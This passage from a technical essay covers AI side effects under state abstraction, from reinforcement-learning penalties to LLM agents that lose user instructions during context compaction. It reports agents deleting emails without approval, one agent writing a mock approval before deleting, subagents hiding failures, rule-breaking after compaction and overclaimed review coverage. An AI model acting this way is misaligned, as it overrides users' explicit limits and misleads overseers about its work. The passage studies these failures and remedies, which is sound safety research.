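Exploring in a simulator that reported the penalties also worked after a reasonable number of episodes. In all these runs, the agent lacked only the penalty, since its state already included the surface under the box, or the puddles and pedestrians near the car.

Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed those variables. The box-pusher had to predict the penalty from whether it was pushing the box, and the car had to predict it from its own speed. Both agents became worse at avoiding side effects. The feedback now looked contradictory, because the same action in what appeared to be the same situation was sometimes harmful and sometimes not.

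Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the floor carries the penalty of 10, a fifth carries the penalty of 5, and the rest carries none, and that the queries cover the floor evenly. The average penalty for a push is then $0.1 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2$, and a predictor whose only input is whether the agent is pushing can do no better than to predict this average for every push. Let the direct route take 10 pushes, 3 of them over the worst surface and the rest over unpenalized floor, while a clean detour takes 14. The predicted penalties are 20 for the direct route and 28 for the detour, but the true penalties are 30 and 0. The feedback therefore gives the agent a further reason to push the box straight across the rug.

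Saisubramanian and colleagues propose using the expected penalty when one state in the model represents several real states that differ in how harmful they are. This is the block average from earlier sections, and it has the same weakness.

The experiment restricted the predictor slightly more than necessary. The box-pusher still had its coordinates, but the predictor didn't use them. With the coordinates, the predictor could have memorised where the rug lay in one room, though this would stop working as soon as someone moved the rug. Similarly, a manager can use its record of past options in place of the vase's state when only the robot can break the vase.

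Contradictory feedback can reveal that a feature is missing. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) describes a method that looks for states in which the agent can't predict what a person will say, and searches for a feature that would explain the differences in feedback. In a simulated delivery task, the method found the missing features and added them to the state. It requires someone to keep giving feedback about the harm, and the missing feature must be available to the robot.

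Another remedy changes the room rather than the agent's state. Saisubramanian and colleagues let a person watch the agent's runs and choose from 24 modifications, such as covering the rug or moving a vase to a corner. Moving the vase incurs a penalty of 1 but prevents a penalty of 5, so it is worth doing. After at most five runs, the person could choose a modification that eliminated the side effects without altering the agent's policy. Learning from feedback failed in the same test, partly because the agent's state had no variable for the rug or the vase.

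*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) widens the range of feedback by combining several formats, and reports fewer side effects in four simulated domains. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues extend the study of side effects to harm caused by the joint actions of several agents. However, none of those agents plans for the others using a coarser state.

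### Relative reachability

Feedback usually arrives after some damage, or requires a person who can anticipate it. An impact penalty instead discourages large changes of any kind, so that nobody has to list what people mind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the reward a measure $d$ of how far the agent's state has moved from a baseline state $s'$:

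$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Their measure counts the states that the agent has put out of reach. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Find the baseline. In the version they prefer, this is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.
2. For each state $s$, compute its reachability $R(x; s)$ from both the current and the baseline state. This is the highest achievable expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $s$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, it is the probability of ever getting there.
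3. Average the losses over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

To catch delayed damage, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a moving belt, they also simulate how both states develop over time and compare the results.

Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of $-1$ per step and no penalty for breaking the vase. Suppose also that breaking the vase is the only thing it can't undo, and that $\gamma_r = 1$. The robot can reach every ground state until the vase breaks, after which it can never reach the half in which the vase is whole. The step that breaks the vase therefore has $d_{RR} = 1/2$, and all other steps have $d_{RR} = 0$. The hall saves 2 steps, so the robot takes the side passage whenever $\beta/2 > 2$, or $\beta > 4$.

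An older measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for a hundred, but not a hundred times larger. With a hundred vases, breaking the first removes half of the initially reachable states, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, so the last 99 together add slightly less to the penalty than the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from people.

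They tested the penalties in small grid worlds, using 20 random seeds and choosing the best $\beta$ for each world. In the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, relative reachability led agents to take the longer path that keeps the box movable. The older measure failed because pushing the box in either direction makes the original state unreachable. In two other worlds, a poor choice of baseline caused new harm. Agents that compared the present with the starting state took a diner's sushi off a conveyor belt to stop him eating it. Some agents that compared the present with a world in which they had never acted rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Relative reachability with the one-step baseline avoided all of these failures.

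These agents represented the full state of the grid and stored the reachability of every pair of states they had encountered. Krakovna and colleagues say that this is intractable in larger worlds, and propose averaging over a set of representative states. The choice of representatives determines what the penalty protects. Suppose the designer picks one ground state from each of the manager's blocks. If the vase is whole in all of them, breaking it makes every representative unreachable and gives the maximum $d$ of 1, but if the vase is broken in all of them, breaking it adds no penalty.

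### Attainable utility and changes inside a block

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states in this sum with goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract from the task reward a penalty of

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{wait})\,\big|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of auxiliary rewards, which can be unrelated to the task. The function $Q_i$ gives the value of an action for an agent that pursues the $i$-th reward optimally, and "wait" means doing nothing. The penalty is large if an action makes these other goals either harder or easier for the agent to pursue.

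Suppose one auxiliary reward gives the parcel robot 1 for each step that starts with a whole vase. With $\gamma = 0.95$, doing nothing is worth $1/0.05 = 20$ and breaking the vase is worth 1, so the difference is 19. If this is the only auxiliary reward, the robot takes the side passage when $19\lambda > 2$, or when $\lambda$ is above about 0.105. If there are nine other auxiliary rewards that don't depend on the vase, the average difference drops to 1.9 and $\lambda$ has to be ten times larger.

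All these numbers come from the ground state. If either penalty is instead computed from the manager's state, the current and baseline states enter only as $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s'_t)$. When the two states differ only in the condition of the vase, their abstract states are identical. Every term in either sum then subtracts a number from itself, so the penalty is zero for any choice of $\beta$ or $\lambda$.

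The penalty at the end of a trip may be nonzero, since the robot has changed rooms, but it can't affect the choice of route. Both options end in "room B, parcel on the robot" and have the same baseline, so they get the same penalty. The manager can learn from the penalty if the worker computes it from the ground state at each step and passes on the total, though this total is averaged like any other ground reward.

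*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's action values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, while the agent runs, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. If the scores depend only on an abstract state, adjusting $\lambda$ can make the agent more cautious about changes that affect the scores, but it can't make the scores reflect a broken vase that the abstract state omits.

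AUP also allows a mixed design, in which the auxiliary rewards depend only on the abstract state but the agent computes the action values from the ground state. For example, suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step in room B. If the shards of a broken vase block the hall, room B becomes harder to reach from room A. The action values then differ and the robot incurs a penalty, even though the auxiliary reward has no term for the vase. If the shards don't affect movement, the values are equal and the penalty is zero. This design protects whatever affects the robot's later abilities, but not objects that are purely ornamental.

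In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward the agent directly for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. If those tasks are all deliveries, this reward gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking an ornament.

### SafeLife and a one-number encoding

The largest of these experiments, by Turner and colleagues in 2020, used a mixed design of this kind to test AUP in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) had stated that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife has billions of states, whereas earlier tests of AUP had used worlds with dozens.

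Turner and colleagues trained an encoder to compress each observation to a single number, using observations from 100,000 steps of random exploration. This number was the only auxiliary reward. They trained a network for 1 million steps to estimate action values for that reward, then trained the agent for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed existing patterns of green cells, which do not affect the task reward. The comparison agent was trained with PPO, a standard learning method, on the task reward alone.

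| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Preserving the agent's ability to control a single number protected many of the green cells, even though one number can't record how they are all arranged. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that an agent can protect only what its reward represents. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers the achievable value of a wide range of rewards, so almost any one of them would reflect some of the damage. But the action values in the penalty are functions of the agent's state, and the encoder was used only to compute the auxiliary reward.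 The experiment therefore doesn't show that a manager could get the same protection from values computed over abstract states.

Protection against side effects was also uneven. A random projection of the image, used in place of the encoder, cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells but did almost nothing in the task with red ones. Encoders with more dimensions mostly led to more side effects, probably because their auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments.

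A penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value matched or beat AUP on side effects in the three tasks where nothing grows by itself, though the agent earned somewhat less reward. The agent usually earned no reward under this penalty when yellow cells appeared at random. Representing every feature is therefore not enough if the penalty also counts changes that the agent didn't cause.

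Raising $\lambda$ isn't a general fix either. With a maximum $\lambda$ of 0.5, the agent became more conservative, and at higher settings it stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero on every seed.

### Optimising a proxy that omits attributes

These experiments show that omitted features are at risk, but not how bad the result can get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the worst case.

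- The world has $L$ attributes, such as the quality and diversity of recommended videos, and a person's utility $U$ rises continuously with each of them.
- Resources are limited. The feasible states satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises continuously with each attribute, and attribute $i$ can't fall below a minimum $b_i$.
- The robot maximises a fixed proxy that rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and ignores the others.
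- The robot can change the attributes in any feasible way, and keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible.

If the process settles, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could improve its score by lowering an ignored attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, no attribute can go below zero, and the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, where utility is 16. Shifting resources to the first two attributes raises utility at first, and it could reach 20 at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. But the proxy is highest at about $(7.07, 7.07, 0, 0)$, where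 utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning here that no attribute can increase without limit while utility stays at or above $u$. Then, for any $u$, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute pushes utility to $u$ or lower, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

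1. Among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy value. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and raise a proxy attribute. The new state is feasible if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, and its proxy value is higher.
3. The best achievable proxy value is therefore higher than any compatible with utility $u$. A robot that gets close enough to it must have left all the states with utility of at least $u$.

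The converse also holds, so without compactness some incomplete proxy can be harmless in this sense. For example, suppose utility is $U = s_1 + s_2$ and the attributes must satisfy $s_1 + s_2 \le 10$. A robot that maximises $s_1$ drives $s_2$ to its minimum, but $s_1$ gains one unit for each unit $s_2$ loses, so utility ends at 10, the highest feasible value.

The parcel robot violates several of the theorem's assumptions. A vase is either whole or broken, so the loss can't exceed the value of one vase. An attribute also doesn't have to compete with the proxy. If the hall takes 7 steps and the side passage 6, the fastest route spares the vase even though the robot's reward doesn't include it. With the 4-step hall, the two compete and the robot breaks the vase. The theorem also assumes complete optimisation. The recommender's utility rises before it falls, so a system that stops optimising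 early may do some good. The result is most worrying for attributes that can keep getting worse and that use resources that could instead increase the proxy, such as users' attention.

The theorem concerns attributes missing from the reward. The proof does not involve what the robot observes, so an unrewarded vase is at risk whether or not the robot's state includes it. If the ground reward penalises breakage and the manager receives that reward, the proxy does not omit the vase, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the manager's state lacks the vase.

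Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better if they can revise the proxy over time, shifting it towards whichever attributes have suffered. A designer can similarly add a penalty for broken vases to the parcel robot's reward, but as long as the manager's state omits the vase, the penalty can only give the manager a blanket preference about the hall, whether or not a vase is there.

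## Language-model agents that continue from a summary

A designer who finds a side effect in a reward-driven agent can add a penalty for it. Agents built on large language models usually run without a reward and receive their users' wishes as text, such as a request not to delete anything without confirmation. At each step, the model reads the session so far, including its instructions and the results of its earlier actions, and writes its next message or action. If the request disappears from that text, the agent has no other record of it.

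A language model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit is called the context window. When a session nears the limit, the software that runs the agent typically has a model summarise the session, deletes the original text and lets the agent continue from the summary. This is called context compaction.

### How a summary resembles an abstract state

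Let $H$ be the history of a session and $C(H)$ its summary. After compaction, the agent's choices depend on $C(H)$ and any later text, much as a manager's choices depend on $\phi(s)$. If two histories have the same summary but only one contains the user's request to wait for confirmation, that request fails the earlier test for an expressible preference, applied to the summary instead of the manager's record.

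Like many abstractions, a summary is meant to preserve the information needed for the task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduce a standard summarization prompt from Anthropic. Its instructions are to include anything that would help the model continue the task, such as the current state and the next steps, with no mention of constraints.

The comparison is loose in other respects. Unlike the function $\phi$, $C$ can give different outputs for the same input. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had models summarise each history ten times. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% of the mean for histories of 4,000 tokens and 69% for histories of 96,000. The summaries of longer histories also differed more in content. One summary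 may therefore omit an instruction that another keeps. The earlier bounds don't apply either, because there is no ground reward from which to calculate the loss. Often there is also only one agent, because the same model writes the summary and acts on it.

The parcel robot and the email agent also lose different information. The manager's state lacks the vase, but the parcel robot's reward still penalises breaking it. After compaction, an email agent can still list every message and observe what it deletes, but it may lack the instruction that made deleting them wrong. It may still hesitate before a drastic step, because habits from training don't depend on the summary. But a user's instructions for one session often exist only in the session's text, so the agent can lose them if the summary omits them.

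### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent used as a personal assistant, deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta (TechBriefly, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to a larger one.

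Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer (post reproduced in Willison 2026). Fortune (2026) also covered the incident. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the task triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Weeks of good behaviour in the test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem if that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

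Wang and colleagues staged a similar situation to measure how often this happens. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent had a tool that deleted emails without any approval step, so the emails were safe only if the agent followed the instruction. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the prompt that OpenClaw uses. The researchers did this 20 times, then continued from each summary with five different phrases, such as "Keep going," none of which authorised a deletion.

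The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. The sessions share 20 beginnings, so the result before compaction comes from 20 independent runs. The summary lacked the instruction in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions.

The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 sessions, even though OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). It deleted nothing in the other 47 sessions without the instruction, so losing an instruction doesn't always lead to a violation.

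### How much survives compaction

Wang and colleagues call this kind of instruction a side constraint. It governs how the agent should work and stays in force, but removing it would not change the task's goal. Other examples are instructions to stay out of a confidential folder, search the web before answering or use metric units.

They added each of 15 side constraints to the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings, which gave 750 tests for most methods. The histories contained about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI that they tested on fewer cases. A language model then judged whether the constraint survived in the shortened history, and its verdicts matched a human annotator's in all 50 cases they checked. The table shows the share of constraints that survived under some of the methods.

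| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the five latest turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average over all methods and settings was 17%, but GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the constraints, while the six other methods kept about 6%. The researchers also made each chat history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably take a constraint from the first conversation to have lapsed. The research histories, except those for GPT-5.4-mini, came from single long sessions, and most methods did poorly on them too.

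Constraints written by people were kept somewhat more often. Wang and colleagues found 126 of these constraints, such as a request to ignore certain error messages, in reports of software problems that coding agents had then worked on. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

In the tool-use setting, summaries kept up to about 90% of constraints when the history had 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as histories grew. The summaries hardly got longer, so longer histories left less room for each instruction. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 about one of 100,000. Cim and colleagues found the same pattern with other material: summaries were 48% as long as a history of 2,000 tokens but only 3% as long as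 one of about 98,000.

An instruction's position in the history also affects how likely it is to survive compaction. In the same setting with the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first user message of a long history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Repeating a constraint helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. Compacting earlier would keep each history short but require more compactions, and Wang and colleagues measured only one compaction at a time.

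### A separate list of constraints

Asking for constraints more explicitly helped but wasn't enough. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction in the chat setting to preserve every lasting user constraint, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A separate constraint extractor did much better, keeping 90.3% of constraints in the chat setting, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. After each user message, a small language model checks whether the message contains an instruction meant to last beyond the current task. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to a list. The software stores this list outside the conversation and attaches it to the summary after every compaction.

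The extractor works because it reads one message at a time and has nothing else to summarise. In the terms used for managers, it adds a variable to the abstract state and keeps that variable out of the step that shortens everything else. It records only what users state and is prompted to leave out uncertain cases, so it can miss a wish that the user only implied. Its list of constraints also needs a way to remove one that the user has lifted, for example by later approving the deletions.

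### When the agent has the instruction and still breaks it

In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also had the agent continue from the same summaries, but restated the constraint in the first message after compaction. The agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 when they didn't restate it. The summaries and mailboxes were identical, so this is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions. Something else must explain the deletions in the 13 sessions where the constraint was restated.

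In one session, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The user hadn't approved any of the deletions in the 13 sessions.

The agent therefore needs this instruction in its context to follow it reliably, but a further test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the instruction's prominence matters too. They gave gpt-oss-120b a request that encouraged it to break one of six constraints, and let it respond freely or use tools. It followed the constraint in 28% of cases when it had never received it, 32% when it worked from a compacted history, and 73% when it had the complete history, with the constraint near the beginning. When the constraint came directly after the summary, the model followed it in 99.7% of cases.

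That last figure is much better than the inbox result, probably because the test covered only the agent's next response. In the inbox, the researchers restated the constraint once and the agent then took many more steps, each of which could go wrong. The summary may also have weakened the reminder by contradicting it. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so an agent that was also reminded to wait would have two conflicting accounts of what the user wants.

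Wang and colleagues tested only one model in the inbox experiment, and a stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes. Their extractor would supply roughly the same reminder, so its high retention rate doesn't guarantee equally good behaviour over a long session.

### Why task scores miss the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing so much through compaction makes agents do worse, using larger models on tasks that take hours. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs without their source code, or train small language models. The study used the same agent software throughout and varied how many tokens could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000.

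GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, yet its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often, and its scores were also similar across settings. When reproducing papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 with 260,000 tokens or more. Its scores for rebuilding programs were roughly the same across settings. The results for training language models varied too much to support a conclusion.

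The program-building task had three rules: the agent could not copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything but its own implementation. Although the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The increase may also partly reflect which models compacted often enough to produce a tenth summary. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

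Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6 of the 96 specifications of what to build (6.2%), but 14 of the 39 instructions about how to work (35.9%) and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The last two rates are about six times the first, though the groups are small. A second model that judged the same summaries found more losses overall but the same contrast.

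These summaries kept 81% of constraints overall, compared with 17% in the earlier study. The difference probably comes from the material and the models. Users had stated all of the constraints here while working on a real project, and over a third specified the product itself. Wang and colleagues mostly inserted constraints unrelated to the surrounding conversation, and used smaller models to summarise it.

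Task scores don't reveal this loss, for two reasons. First, the agent can recover much of what it needs for a good score by rereading its work so far in its files, but the rules were only in the deleted text. Second, the score depends only on the finished product, so two agents whose programs pass the same tests get the same score, even if one of them downloaded the original source code. Such a score resembles a reward that counts the parcel robot's steps and leaves out the vase.

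Salle and colleagues therefore rescored the runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however often the agent had compacted. The new scores fell from 0.03 below the average in runs with no compactions to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. But there were few violations, and runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more time to break a rule.

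The evidence that missing rules caused the violations is weak. For Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 program-building runs with violations broke a rule before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues then looked at runs that had followed the rules up to that point, and checked each rule after each compaction. Agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). In both comparisons, violations were more common when the rule was missing, as expected, but the differences could be due to chance.

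The inbox experiment gave a clearer result because its task led directly to the forbidden action. An agent that has just listed hundreds of unwanted emails may well delete them next, while one rebuilding a program can take many steps without any reason to use the internet.

### Orchestrators and subagents

Some language-model systems have two levels. An orchestrator divides a task into parts and sends each part to a subagent, which works in its own context and returns a report. If the orchestrator receives only these reports, it closely resembles the manager in a hierarchical agent. Its brief to a subagent plays the role of an option, and the report is all the orchestrator observes when the subagent stops.

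*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that searches the web itself. Each question required several separate facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. The orchestrator and its subagents used the same model, but only the subagents could search, and the orchestrator received only their final answers. The table shows average accuracy over four models and four sets of questions.

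| Arrangement | Facts from before the models' training cutoff | Facts from after it |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation did little harm when the orchestrator might already know the answer, but it did more for newer facts, where the orchestrator depended on its subagents. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's policy on automated visitors blocked the subagent, which didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. The parcel robot's manager would be in a similar position if the hall were locked and the worker reported only that it had no parcel to deliver.

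Telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains. One reason may be that orchestrators don't always accept a correct report. When a subagent correctly gave 2016 as the year of a novel, the orchestrator overruled it because it remembered 2022. As in the inbox case, the agent had the correct information but didn't act on it.

The content of the report matters as well. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents report their progress, a proposed change of plan and the evidence behind it. Removing any of these lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Subagents' reports can also omit warnings. In tests by Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, orchestrators that read a suspect file themselves noticed its missing provenance in all 180 cases, while reports from weaker subagents mentioned it in only 96 of 180.

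Information can also get lost when an orchestrator briefs a subagent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that had a subagent write a program for reviewing contracts. The orchestrator's instructions named the field that would contain the uploaded file, but the orchestrator left that name out of its brief. The finished program looked in other fields and never read the contract. A user's request to leave something alone could get lost in the same way, since a subagent that starts with a fresh context has only what the orchestrator passes on.

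These studies mostly measured accuracy and task success, so applying their findings to side effects is an inference. A subagent that reported a completed task without mentioning what it damaged would leave the orchestrator with the same record as a careful subagent would. Unlike the parcel robot's manager, the orchestrator could still investigate if it had access to the files or could ask another subagent to check.

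Delegation can also help a system find more. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 1,200 runs in which agents reviewed collections of documents, with subagents required in half the runs and prohibited in the other half. Requiring subagents increased the share of the material the agents read and the share of planted findings they reported. However, when a review was incomplete, the final report could still mislead its reader about how much the agents had covered.

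## Ways to keep a preference visible to the manager

A designer can look for missing distinctions before anything breaks. The check applies the condition for an expressible preference to concrete examples:

1. List the preferences that people have about the agent's work, including any that the reward leaves out.
2. For each preference, write down two ground histories that people rank differently and that are otherwise as similar as possible.
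3. Compute the manager's record of each history. If the two records are identical, the manager cannot express the preference.

For the parcel robot, one history could be a trip in which it breaks a vase in the hall, and the other a trip through an empty hall. A simulator can generate such pairs by changing one feature of the starting state and running the same options again. A single failure proves that the manager lacks a distinction, but an untested pair could still fail no matter how many others pass.

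Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the manager can act on the preference. Suppose the worker tells the manager after each trip whether anything broke. The records of the two trips now differ, but only after the vase has broken. The designer should therefore repeat the test on histories that stop just before a choice, and compare situations in which people would want different choices. The table assumes the ground reward and a caretaker who puts out a vase before one random trip in ten.

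| What the manager receives | Complete trips differ in the record | Situations differ before the choice | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room and parcel only | No | No | Always takes the hall, average −5 |
| Damage report after each trip | Yes | No | Always takes the hall, average −5 |
| Vase sensor before each trip | Yes | Yes | Avoids the hall when it holds a vase, average −4.2 |

The test also works for language-model agents. A developer can write two sessions that differ in only one instruction, have the model summarise each several times, and count how often the summaries preserve the difference.

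### Adding the feature to the state

A manager that observes the vase can hold the full conditional preference. The constraint extractor makes this possible for a manager that works from a summary, and so does a memory of past options when those options determine the feature.

Adding features to the manager's state makes the state space larger. The parcel robot's manager has 6 states, from 2 rooms and 3 places for the parcel. If a broken vase stays broken, its condition matters on all later trips, so the designer has to add it to every state, which doubles the total to 12. Ten such objects would make $6 \times 2^{10} = 6{,}144$ states. A feature that matters only briefly adds fewer. If the caretaker decides at random before each trip whether the vase will be in the hall, the vase matters only in "room A, parcel on the robot", and splitting that one state brings the total to 7. The designer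 can also merge several features into one, such as "something fragile is in the hall". Ten objects then only double the number of states, but the manager can no longer treat a lamp differently from a vase.

Changing the state abstraction doesn't require access to the agent's learning algorithm. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sits between an agent and its environment and lets a person alter states, actions and rewards. The person can use it to replace each state $s$ with its abstraction $\phi(s)$, and can add features while the agent is learning.

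A manager that observes the vase may still break it. Suppose the robot has $n$ parcels to deliver, the vase is whole at the start, nobody replaces it, and the trips back always use the side passage. Sparing the vase loses $6n$ points on the outward trips, while breaking it on the first trip loses $4n + 10$. With more than five parcels, a manager that plans for the whole day will break the vase on the first trip and use the hall from then on. An owner who finds this unacceptable needs a higher penalty, or a limit instead of a penalty.

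### Separate cost estimates

If the designer wants to keep the manager's state small, the workers can supply the missing information when the manager chooses. Each option then comes with two numbers that the worker computes from the ground state. One is the expected reward $r(s,o)$ without any penalty for damage. The other is the expected damage

$$c(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} c_k \,\right],$$

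where $c_i$ is 1 if step $i$ breaks a vase and 0 otherwise. For a single delivery, the manager picks the option with the highest $r(s,o) - w\,c(s,o)$, where $w$ is the weight of a vase. When there is a vase in the hall, the hall option has a reward of $-4$ and damage of 1, and the side passage has a reward of $-6$ and no damage. The manager takes the side passage if $w$ is above 2. When the hall is empty, both options have zero damage and the manager takes the hall.

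MAXQ also gives its manager fresh estimates from the workers, but it adds everything into one total. Keeping the damage separate lets the owner change $w$ later without retraining the workers, and give vases and lamps different weights if each has its own estimate. Ten kinds of damage and two options require 20 damage estimates per choice, while adding ten yes-or-no features to the state multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

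These estimates cover only the options the manager can choose now. A manager that plans ten trips at the start of the day has an exact damage estimate for the first trip and only averages for the other nine, because it can't predict from its abstract state where the caretaker will put vases. The estimates can also become wrong when engineers retrain a worker, just as a stored average reward can.

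### Limits on the workers

If an owner wants to limit damage, the designer can impose the limit on the workers. The standard model is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds auxiliary rewards to an ordinary decision process and sets a minimum for the expected total of each. The agent then looks for the policy that earns the most ordinary reward while meeting every minimum.

In Realizable Abstractions, an option is already the solution to such a problem. For each promised transition, Cipollone and colleagues have the worker solve

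$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{x'} \ge \frac{\tilde h(x') - \beta}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every next block } x'.$$

$V^\pi$ is the reward earned inside the block, and $V^\pi_{x'}$ is the discounted probability of leaving for block $x'$. A side-effect limit $d$ would be one more constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

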